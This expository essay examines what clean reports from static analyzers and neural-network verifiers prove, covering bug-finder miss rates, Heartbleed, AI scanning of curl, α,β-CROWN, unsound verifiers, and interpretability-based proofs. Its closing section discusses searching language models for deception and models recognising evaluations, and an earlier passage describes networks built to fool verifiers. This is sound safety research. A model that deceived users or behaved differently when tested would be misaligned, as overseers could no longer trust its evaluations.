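The guarantee still holds if each dismissal comes with a proof. In one OWASP program, an attacker's input could reach a database command only if `(7 * 18) + 106 > 200` was false. The agent calculated that the left side is 232, so the condition is always true. A short program can check that calculation, so no one has to trust the agent. Two methods can prove less obvious cases. Model checking explores all the states of a simplified program, and symbolic execution collects the conditions along a path and looks for a contradiction. Du and colleagues note that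 both have trouble with very large programs.

A proof that a reported error cannot occur must cover every path to it. An analyzer may report only one of several paths to a division by zero, and proving that path impossible does not rule out the others.

A language model can still find the proof, which is the hard part. It could suggest a loop invariant or a missing relation between two variables, and the analyzer would check the suggestion before using it, as Verasco checks the results of its unverified polyhedron calculations.

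Some dismissals rest on facts that aren't in the code, such as the number of positions on a switch, and engineers have to declare these facts as assumptions instead. One of Johnson and colleagues' participants wanted a similar way to record that a warning is harmless now but could matter under certain conditions. Most tools only let programmers suppress a warning, and the suppression can remain after the reason for it is gone. Xiong and Zhang cite evidence that 50.8 percent of suppressions no longer hide any warning because the code has changed, though they could still hide a real error introduced later.

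## What a clean report from a bug-finder shows

When a bug-finder reports nothing, the program may still have bugs of a kind the tool doesn't check for, such as a controller raising an aircraft's nose when it should lower it. The tool may also have missed bugs of the kinds it does check for.

A tool's manual lists the properties it checks, but someone has to measure how many bugs of those kinds it misses. The miss rate is the number of missed bugs divided by the total number of bugs of the checked kinds, and nobody knows either number for a large program. Researchers can test a tool only on known bugs.

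The overlap between two tools' findings gives a rough estimate of the total number of errors. In the comparison on OpenSSL, Pulse-X found 19 errors that developers later fixed, and Infer reported 8 of them, or 42 percent. If Infer finds 42 percent of all such errors, and it found 39, the total is about 93. The two tools together found 50, so about 43 would remain unfound. This estimate assumes that the errors Pulse-X finds are no easier for Infer than the rest. Both tools probably find the simplest errors, in which case the true total is higher.

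### Known bugs in Java and C

Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, tested Infer, Google's Error Prone, and SpotBugs (the successor to FindBugs) on 594 bugs that developers had fixed in 15 Java projects. The three bug-finders raised 5,247 warnings on the code before the fixes. Habib and Pradel kept a warning only if it was on a line that the fix changed or disappeared after the fix, which left 153 candidates to inspect by hand.

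One candidate concerned this constructor:

```java
public Week(Date time, TimeZone zone) {
    this(time, RegularTimePeriod.DEFAULT_TIME_ZONE, Locale.getDefault());
}
```

One warning was that a constructor ignored an argument. The developers fixed the bug by passing on `zone` instead of the default, so the tool had found it. Another candidate match was a coincidence, because the warning was about a missing annotation on a method, while the bug was that the method used a fast multiplication routine for numbers the routine couldn't handle.

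The three tools together found 27 of the 594 bugs, less than 5 percent. Twenty-three of the 27 were found by only one tool, so running a second or third tool did help.

An earlier study, by Thung and colleagues in 2012, estimated that bug-finding tools found 50 to 95 percent of bugs. It counted a bug as found if any warning fell on one of the faulty lines, and one tool flagged up to 57 percent of all lines. By that measure, a tool that flagged 57 percent of lines at random would find 92 percent of the bugs that span three lines.

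Habib and Pradel also examined a random sample of 20 missed bugs. Fourteen had nothing to do with any pattern the tools look for. Typically, a programmer had forgotten a special case in an algorithm specific to that application. If the other six were all of kinds the tools check, then about 170 of the 567 missed bugs were too, and the tools found 27 of roughly 197 such bugs, or 14 percent. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 percent. On this estimate, most of the bugs were of kinds the tools don't check, but the tools also missed most bugs of the kinds they do check.

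More rules would let a bug-finder catch some of the bugs its current rules don't cover, though someone would have to think of each rule first. Mehrpour and LaToza took problems that people had found in code review and reformulated them as rules. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), they concluded that static analysis might be able to detect as many as three quarters of all bugs.

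For C, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, used 192 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 27 programs with 1.15 million lines in total. They ran five free analyzers, including Infer and CodeQL, and a commercial one they didn't name. Reports of vulnerabilities often name only the faulty function, so the researchers checked whether a tool had flagged the function, not the exact line. The results depend on what counts as finding a vulnerability:

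| A vulnerability counts as found if | Missed by the best tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| the tool flags at least one affected function, for any reason | 47% | 30% |
| the tool flags at least one affected function, with the right class of error | 70% | 57% |
| the tool flags every affected function, with the right class of error | 80% | 69% |

The combinations flagged about 8,300 more functions than the best single tool did, or about 15 percent of the programs' 55,203 functions. On the most lenient count, people would have to look at all of these extra functions to find 34 more vulnerabilities.

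Errors in handling memory and similar resources made up 117 of the 192 vulnerabilities. The tools check for these errors, but all six combined still missed between 32 and 66 percent of them. In the two classes that the fewest tools support, they identified only two of 19 vulnerabilities with the right class. Some results are unfair to individual tools. The version of Infer was from 2018, and CodeQL scored zero on one group of programs because it had produced nothing after running for two weeks.

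Both studies may also underestimate the tools, because they use bugs that got past the projects' own checks. If a programmer runs an analyzer and fixes an error before submitting the code, that error never appears in a collection of such bugs.

We can use a tool's miss rate to calculate how much a clean report lowers the chance that code contains a vulnerability. Suppose that chance is 50 percent before the tool runs, and the tool never flags code that has no vulnerability. A clean report lowers the chance to 32 percent if the tool misses 47 percent of vulnerabilities, but only to 44 percent if it misses 80 percent.

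### Why planted bugs flatter a tool

Tools do much better on bugs planted by researchers than on real ones. Lipp and colleagues cite a test in which Infer found 79 percent of the bugs in four categories of Juliet, the collection NIST used in its evaluation. In their own study, Infer was among the three tools that found the fewest vulnerabilities.

People usually plant a bug by changing a single instruction, for example to make a loop run one element past the end of an array. The mistake and its consequence are then a line or two apart. People also choose the bug from a list of known categories, so it nearly always violates a property that some tool checks. None of the planted bugs resembles the 14 in Habib and Pradel's sample that matched no pattern.

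A real vulnerability in the library Libxml2 looked roughly like this:

```c
size_t size = strlen(str) + 1;
char *p = malloc(HEADER + size);
if (!p) return NULL;
strcpy(p + HEADER, str);
```

If the string is long enough, the size calculation overflows and wraps around to a small number. The program then allocates too little memory, and the last line writes past the end of it. None of the six analyzers flagged the calculation. Three analyzers flagged later lines, including Flawfinder, which mainly searches the text for functions that have caused trouble before, such as `strcpy`. Such a warning counts as finding the vulnerability, but a programmer could easily read it and not notice the overflow.

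### Misses that came to light at Facebook

Facebook's engineers estimated from experience how many bugs their analyzers missed. For Zoncolan, the security analyzer, they looked at severe security bugs found by any method, including manual reviews and bug bounty reports from outsiders. Zoncolan had found 43.3 percent of these bugs, more than either manual reviews or bug bounty reports.

Nearly all the severe bugs that Zoncolan didn't catch were outside the properties it checked. It caught 333 severe bugs in six months, 211 of them in new code changes and 122 in existing code. If these are the 43.3 percent of severe bugs attributed to Zoncolan, people found about 436 others. Yet in more than two years of use, the engineers learned of only about 11 bugs in Zoncolan's categories that it had missed. Some of these misses came from faults in Zoncolan.

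In the year to March 2018, the engineers learned of only three data races in the Android app that RacerD had missed, and mistakes in RacerD's code caused all three misses.

These counts are lower bounds. A missed bug is counted only if it causes visible trouble and someone traces the trouble to the bug and recognizes that the analyzer should have caught it. A data race may cause a crash once in a million runs and leave no clue in the crash log. An attacker who finds a security hole has good reason not to report it.

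Suppose each missed race has a 10 percent chance of being discovered within a year. If there were 28 missed races, there would be a 5 percent chance that nobody discovered any of them that year. On the same assumption, 11 known misses would suggest about 110 in total.

### Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed a hole in OpenSSL called Heartbleed, which had been in released versions for two years. OpenSSL lets one computer send another a short message to check that the connection still works, and the other sends the same data back. The message includes a statement of its own length. In simplified form, the code that replied was:

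```c
unsigned int length = (p[0] << 8) | p[1];   /* as stated by the sender */
memcpy(reply, p + 2, length);
```

An attacker could send one byte of data and claim to have sent 65,535. OpenSSL then copied whatever followed that byte in its memory into the reply, which could include passwords and secret keys.

Coverity regularly scanned OpenSSL as part of a free service for open-source projects, but it had not reported Heartbleed, even though it already looked for untrusted numbers that control how much memory a program copies. *Heartbleed and static analysis* (Lippert, 2014) explains that finding the dangerous operation is easy, because any call to `memcpy` could be one, but working out which data is untrusted is harder. In OpenSSL, the path from the network to the vulnerable `memcpy` call was so convoluted that Coverity's engineers had trouble following it by hand. *A New Development for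 Coverity and Heartbleed* (Regehr) reports that changing the tool's settings didn't help.

The engineers then noticed that the code assembles the length from two separate bytes. Programs usually do this to convert a number from the byte order used on networks to the one their processor uses. *Detecting Heartbleed with static analysis*, from Black Duck, which now owns Coverity, describes the resulting rule. If a program rearranges bytes and combines them into a larger number, the analyzer treats that number as untrusted and reports an error if it controls an array index or the size of a copy. With this rule, Coverity found Heartbleed without tracing the data back to the network.

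The rule contains nothing specific to OpenSSL, and according to *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar*, GrammaTech quickly confirmed that its competing tool, CodeSonar, could use the same idea. But the engineers already knew about Heartbleed when they designed the rule, so catching it doesn't show how many similar bugs the rule would catch. Regehr points out that it is also hard to decide when a program has checked a number well enough to trust it, for example whether a test against a very large limit is enough.

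### A codebase with no warnings left

The history of curl shows that bugs can remain after several bug-finders have nothing more to report. curl is an open-source tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with about 176,000 lines of C and an estimated 30 billion installations. In *A new breed of analyzers*, its lead developer, Stenberg, says that the project continuously runs Coverity, CodeSonar, CodeQL and two tools based on Clang, and fixes everything they report. It also uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

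In September 2025, a security researcher named Joshua Rogers sent the project a list of more than 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with ZeroPath, a code analyzer that uses AI. The developers made about 50 fixes from this list. They considered many of the other items too minor to change, and some were false alarms. More lists followed, and the total soon passed 400. Four of the problems show why the older tools had been silent:

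| Problem in curl | What it takes to recognize it |
|---|---|
| An early return skips the call that frees a buffer | a standard check for memory leaks |
| The telnet code sends a byte with the value 255 once, where the protocol requires it twice | knowledge of the telnet protocol |
| The TFTP code accepts data from any address in the middle of a transfer | knowledge of how a TFTP program should behave |
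| A comment describes an argument as optional, but the program crashes without it | comparing the comment with the code |

The telnet, TFTP and comment problems were outside the properties that general-purpose analyzers check. The memory leak was of a standard kind, but it had been in the code for more than a decade. Stenberg suspects that the older tools had never examined much of the code where the AI tools found problems. The older tools analyze only what a particular build compiles, and curl can be built for too many combinations of systems and optional libraries to analyze them all. The AI tools read the source files directly. A clean report from the older tools therefore gave no evidence about the code that their builds left out.

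*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl by May 2026, including probably a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. That is a modest share of the project's work, because curl's developers normally fix several hundred bugs per release. Most of the AI findings were small mistakes, such as confused variables and return codes.

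### The Mythos scan and later findings

On 6 May 2026, curl's developers received a report from a scan with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to only a few organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The developers agreed with one and rated it low in severity. They classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false alarms, because curl's documentation already described the behavior. The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. According to the report, the scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

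Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not much better than earlier AI tools and that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. He does consider AI tools far better than traditional analyzers at finding security flaws. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others took the short list as a sign of how secure curl already was.

Later findings count against the idea that little was left to find. By May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in total. That number reached 215 with the release of version 8.22.0, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more for October. Some of the new vulnerabilities may have entered the code after May, but others had been there for years. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes a use-after-free error in every version from 7.44.0, released in 2015, to 8.21.0, released in June 2026. This memory-safety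 vulnerability was therefore in the code that Mythos scanned, in the HTTP/2 part, which the report listed as covered. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes another memory-safety vulnerability that was probably in the scanned code. Both are low in severity and occur only when a program uses rare features. Traditional bug-finders also check for use-after-free errors, and their reports on curl had been clean for years.

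In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a much more serious use-after-free error, found with the company's new OSS Scanner. After a failed HTTP/2 upload, curl could keep a pointer to memory it had already freed. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, under conditions hard to meet in practice, run its own code on the user's machine. This error may have entered the code after the Mythos scan.

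OSS Scanner sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the developers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about | 1 |

The scanner greatly overstated how serious the problems were, but 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix. Stenberg adds that most of these bugs were theoretical and that no user had ever run into them.

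### Reading code without a fixed property

A language model that reads code without checking for a specific property can find kinds of bug for which nobody has written a rule. From January to November 2026, the curl developers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of them. Even a sound proof that curl had no memory errors would therefore have left about 67. However, Stenberg says that the models find more instances of the kinds of error programmers already know, rather than new kinds.

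A clean report from a model is even harder to interpret than one from a traditional bug-finder. Coverity runs a known list of checks, and anyone can repeat a run and get the same result. A model's report may list the files it covered and the errors it looked for, but that is the model's own description, and it can miss bugs in files it covered. A different prompt or another run may find different bugs. Measured miss rates would help, but they apply only to one model with one set-up, and a newer model soon replaces it.

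A model's misses are also harder to learn from than a static analyzer's. Coverity's engineers could find out why their tool had missed Heartbleed and write a rule that applied to every program they analyzed afterward. If a model overlooks a use-after-free error, its developers may not be able to tell why, and running it again may not help. One remedy is to have the model write a checker for each bug it finds, as KNighter does with Linux patches.

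## Proving narrow properties of neural networks

A trained neural network is a program, and researchers have applied abstract interpretation to it with almost no changes to the technique. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A basic network has no loops or pointers, so an analyzer needs neither widening nor a model of memory. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle either, because the network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. The difficulty is keeping the analysis precise across thousands or millions of neurons whose values depend on one another.

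### Robustness and the ACAS Xu rules

A property of a network usually has the form "for every input in a region C, the output lies in a set S". *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes this as h(x) > 0 for all x in C, where h(x) is a number computed from the network's output on x that is positive when the output is acceptable. For an image classifier, h(x) can be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

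The most common property is local robustness. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the requirement that a network give the same label to every input in the neighborhood of a given input. Researchers concentrated on it because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. Robustness is also easy to specify. A researcher can require that the label stay the same when each pixel changes by at most one step on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas nobody can write a formula for which images show a cat. As with run-time errors, the specification leaves out what the program is for, so a network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it perfectly.

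The other standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers built a prototype from 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One rule is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Because there are only five inputs, engineers can state the right behavior for whole ranges of situations, which they can't do for images.

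The solver Reluplex made these rules a standard test. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that the solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### A network with two neurons

This network has one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1:

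h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
h₂ = ReLU(x)
y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. Up to x = 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0, so y equals x. Beyond that, y is x − (x − 0.5), which equals 0.5. The true range of y is therefore [0, 0.5], but interval analysis of the whole input range gives [−0.5, 1]. The lower bound combines h₂ = 0, which requires x = 0, with h₁ = 0.5, which requires x = 1.

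Splitting the input at 0.5 removes the false alarm:

| x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |

Both halves give a lower bound of 0, so y is never negative. Splitting is the neural-network version of trace partitioning, which Astrée uses to keep the two branches of an `if` separate. A ReLU is an `if` that tests whether its input is positive, and the split separates the runs where the first neuron outputs 0 from those where it is active.

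Splitting alone doesn't prove every true bound. On a piece [a, b] of the upper half, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 0.5 + (b − a). With fifty pieces of width 0.01, this proves y ≤ 0.51, but no finite number of pieces is enough to prove y ≤ 0.5.

A relational description, which expresses bounds on h₁ and h₂ in terms of x, gives tighter bounds on y. Over the whole input range, h₂ equals x and h₁ is at most 0.5x. Therefore y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative, and the analyzer doesn't need to split anything. For the upper bound, it needs a line that lies on or below h₁. The line x − 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5, which is exact. The line 0 is also valid but gives only y ≤ 1, so the result depends on which line the analyzer uses.

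The precision of interval analysis also depends on how the network computes its answer. The one-neuron network y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) gives the same output as the earlier network for every x, and plain interval analysis computes its exact range, [0, 0.5]. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes theorems that guarantee such networks exist more generally, but the construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain.

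### From AI2 to α,β-CROWN

Gehr and colleagues describe their AI2 as the first analyzer for deep networks that was both sound and scalable. They wrote transfer functions for the common kinds of layer so they could use the existing theory and abstract domains. In 2019, Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons, like the lines in the example.

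α,β-CROWN, now the leading tool, tunes these lines. In the example, any line s(x − 0.5) with a slope s between 0 and 1 lies on or below h₁. The tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound, using gradient ascent, a relative of the method that trains networks. If the bound is still too loose, it splits the problem, either by input range or by whether a chosen neuron is active, and bounds each part separately. It splits again only where the proof still fails. This procedure is called branch and bound, and it runs on graphics processors, which can handle many parts at once.

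Once the analyzer has fixed whether each ReLU is active, the network is linear and the analyzer can bound it exactly. In exact arithmetic, branch and bound would therefore prove or disprove any property of this kind for a ReLU network, given enough time. But 300 ReLUs can be active or inactive in 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. No verifier is likely to be fast on all networks. For one of the competition's benchmarks, the designer translated logic puzzles into networks, so that a network violates its property exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would also solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

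### What the tools can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, runs all the verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the task by proving the property or finding a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

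| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Predictors of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

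The overall share depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Almost a third came from the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the figure is 91 percent. Reluplex sometimes needed days on ACAS Xu, but here the time limit was 116 seconds and many checks took about two seconds. The tools found 47 violations on ACAS Xu, so the prototype networks break some of the rules.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer properties allow every pixel to change. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed the tasks that a simple method could already prove. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are also harder to bound because they multiply values that all depend on the input. The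 designers had made these transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one kind of layer to help the verifiers.

Another way to make proofs easier is to train the network for them. This reverses the approach of Astrée's designers, who fitted the analyzer to a family of programs. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way. For changes of up to 2 steps in 255, the best network labeled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 percent of all test images would stay correctly labeled under any such change. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design was correct on only 57.2 percent and provably robust on 35.5 percent. Even these networks can be slow to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks.

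### Unsound verifiers

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks in 2026. These results may be correct, but the benchmark can't confirm them because its designers had removed nearly all tasks with known counterexamples. In 2023 the tool Marabou also reported 100 percent on vision transformers, and its results turned out to be unsound.

Zhou and colleagues built a test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and correct answers nearby, and kept the 206 counterexamples that strong automated attacks failed to find. Each counterexample made a property false, so any tool that reported a proof of that property had to be wrong. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 19 of the 20 false properties for vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used an outside solver, but nobody established the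 cause.

α,β-CROWN and a rival, NeuralSAT, both failed on networks with average pooling, where a layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. If the windows overlap, this computes bounds for a different network. When they split on neurons, both tools passed all ten faulty cases on two of these networks. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

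In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had one penalty in the regular track, on a newer version of this test. The penalty count includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so this may not have been a false proof. Vibecheck, which came second and solved 3,108 tasks, had no penalties. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

A correct verifier can still prove a property that fails in deployment if it assumes different arithmetic from what the deployed network uses. In single precision, for example, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behavior in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results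 on these networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but an attacker could supply one on purpose.

The remedies resemble those for program analyzers. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a tool that checks a verifier's transfer functions and, if one fails, constructs a network that exposes the fault. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds.

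### How far this is from language models

These tools can cover only a small part of a language system, as the competition's sentence classifiers show. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier analyzes only the second network. It checks a box of points around each sentence's known paraphrases, so it doesn't cover a paraphrase that the language model places outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

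The first problem in verifying a whole language model is the number of possible inputs. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. Abstract interpretation avoids this by using the model's weights, but its bounds get looser with every layer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

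The most ambitious result on GPT-2 concerns a very weak property. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model's next token stays the same under perturbations of size at most 0.002. The method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. It doesn't fully prove the property, because it multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent, but some results were unsound. A factor of 2 eliminated the unsound results in the tests.

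Larger changes often make the property false. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token 21 percent of the time. They state that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model, so they verified single layers. They tried to prove that the strongest features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a layer's activity into features people can label, stay among the strongest when the input changes. Even after retraining an autoencoder to be easier to verify, they could guarantee this for only two or three of its 20 strongest features.

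Today's largest models have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2. Even with faster verifiers, researchers would still have to specify the property they want to prove. "The next token stays the same" is a precise property, but nobody has a formula for the set of answers that would help someone build a weapon.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN don't use an explanation of what a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an explanation makes a proof shorter. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

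Running a model on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. The accuracy averages 99.92 percent across the models. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined the weights. The models use attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight in that average by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates, and the model copies it to the output. The order of the numbers has little effect on the output.

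The first shortcut uses the averaging. One example input is 50, 20, 35, 10. If the model outputs 50 on all the related inputs that mix 50 and 10 with at most one of the other two numbers, it must also output 50 on the original. The proof therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst-case order of those numbers, which reduces the work further but loses a little accuracy.

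The next shortcut uses the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Instead of checking each number well below the maximum, the proof groups them and assumes the worst case for the group. This saves more work but loses more precision:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
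| Smaller numbers grouped | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The correction in the last two rows addresses the same problem that caused the false alarm on `x - y + 1`. Suppose a score is the sum of −y and y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The sum is z, so it is never negative. Adding the separate minimums of the two parts gives −10, because the first minimum uses y = 10 and the second uses y = 0. Gross and colleagues average the second part over z, which gives y + 0.5, and move that average into the first part. The parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their minimums add up to 0.

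They tried 102 proof strategies. Proofs that used more of the explanation tended to be shorter, and among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof of this kind can therefore also test an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes.

The main obstacle was the small irregularities that the explanation left out. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, each of which consists of one strong pattern plus such irregularities. When Gross and colleagues kept only the patterns and assumed that the irregularities combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

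Later work covered more kinds of network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proved how a layer of ReLU neurons, which earlier explanations had treated as a black box, does its part of a modular-addition task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that other researchers got a tighter bound at the same proof length by using a more detailed explanation of networks that learn group operations.

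That paper also addresses the need to write each proof by hand, by giving a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activity of many layers with a single list of features. The recipe bounds the error at each layer by a multiple of the error at the previous layer, plus a new error. If the multiple were 2, the bound on an initial error would grow 4,096-fold over 12 layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within single layers of neurons but useless for the whole model.

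### How much understanding a proof needs

The ACAS Xu results show that a narrow property can be proved without a human explanation of the network. α,β-CROWN settles all 186 checks without any information about what the 300 neurons represent. It still has to bound the neurons' values, much as Astrée had to track every variable, and it can split the problem finely because there are only five inputs.

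When there are too many cases to check separately, the proof has to use facts about how the network calculates. In the experiments on finding the largest number, these facts didn't fully explain the network, but the unexplained part had to be small enough that assuming the worst about it weakened the guarantee only slightly. These experiments used toy models and measured accuracy on the whole task, which isn't a narrow property. A narrower property, such as never outputting 63 when all four numbers are below 10, might need fewer facts, but Gross and colleagues didn't test this.

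A proof can rely on facts that no person discovered or understands, as long as a program can check them. α,β-CROWN already finds slopes and splits automatically, just as Astrée finds loop invariants once it has the right domains. But nobody has yet found a kind of description that keeps the bounds tight from the first layer of a language model to the last.

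## Searching a language model for one property instead of explaining all of it

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never deceive its users, so researchers look for evidence in the model's behavior and in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes text. They can try to explain all of this activity or look only for signs of one kind of behavior, such as deception. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind initially aimed to explain all of it, and both have since moved toward narrower questions.

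### Listing every feature

Olah explains in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that safety researchers would like to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every input, including strange ones, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance on a sample of inputs. Olah suggests that a complete set of a model's features might make such claims checkable. If every state of the network is a combination of known features, then going through those features covers, in some sense, everything the model can do, including dangers nobody had thought to look for. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety center, calls this approach enumerative safety. Olah describes the idea as vague and highly speculative.

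The list is hard to make because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. For example, a plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active with strength 1, a measurement along either of the other directions gives −0.5, although those features are absent. Sparse autoencoders can recover many such directions from a real network, but nobody knows how many there should be, so nobody can tell when the list is complete. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions the view of features that the plan relies on.

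Even a complete list of a model's features would not settle whether the model is dangerous. A model that can summarize a crime novel has to represent deceit somehow. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but the researchers say that the existence of these features alone shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They think a satisfactory analysis would probably have to explain the circuits these features belong to, which are the connections through which features affect one another and the output. The useful claim would then be something like "no deception feature influences the answers to users' questions", which is much harder to check than a list. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability* adds that the risk often comes from high-level behaviors rather than individual features.

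### The turn to narrower questions

Targeted interpretability examines a network's internals for one stated property. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work whose success they could measure on today's models. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, as a case where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behavior.

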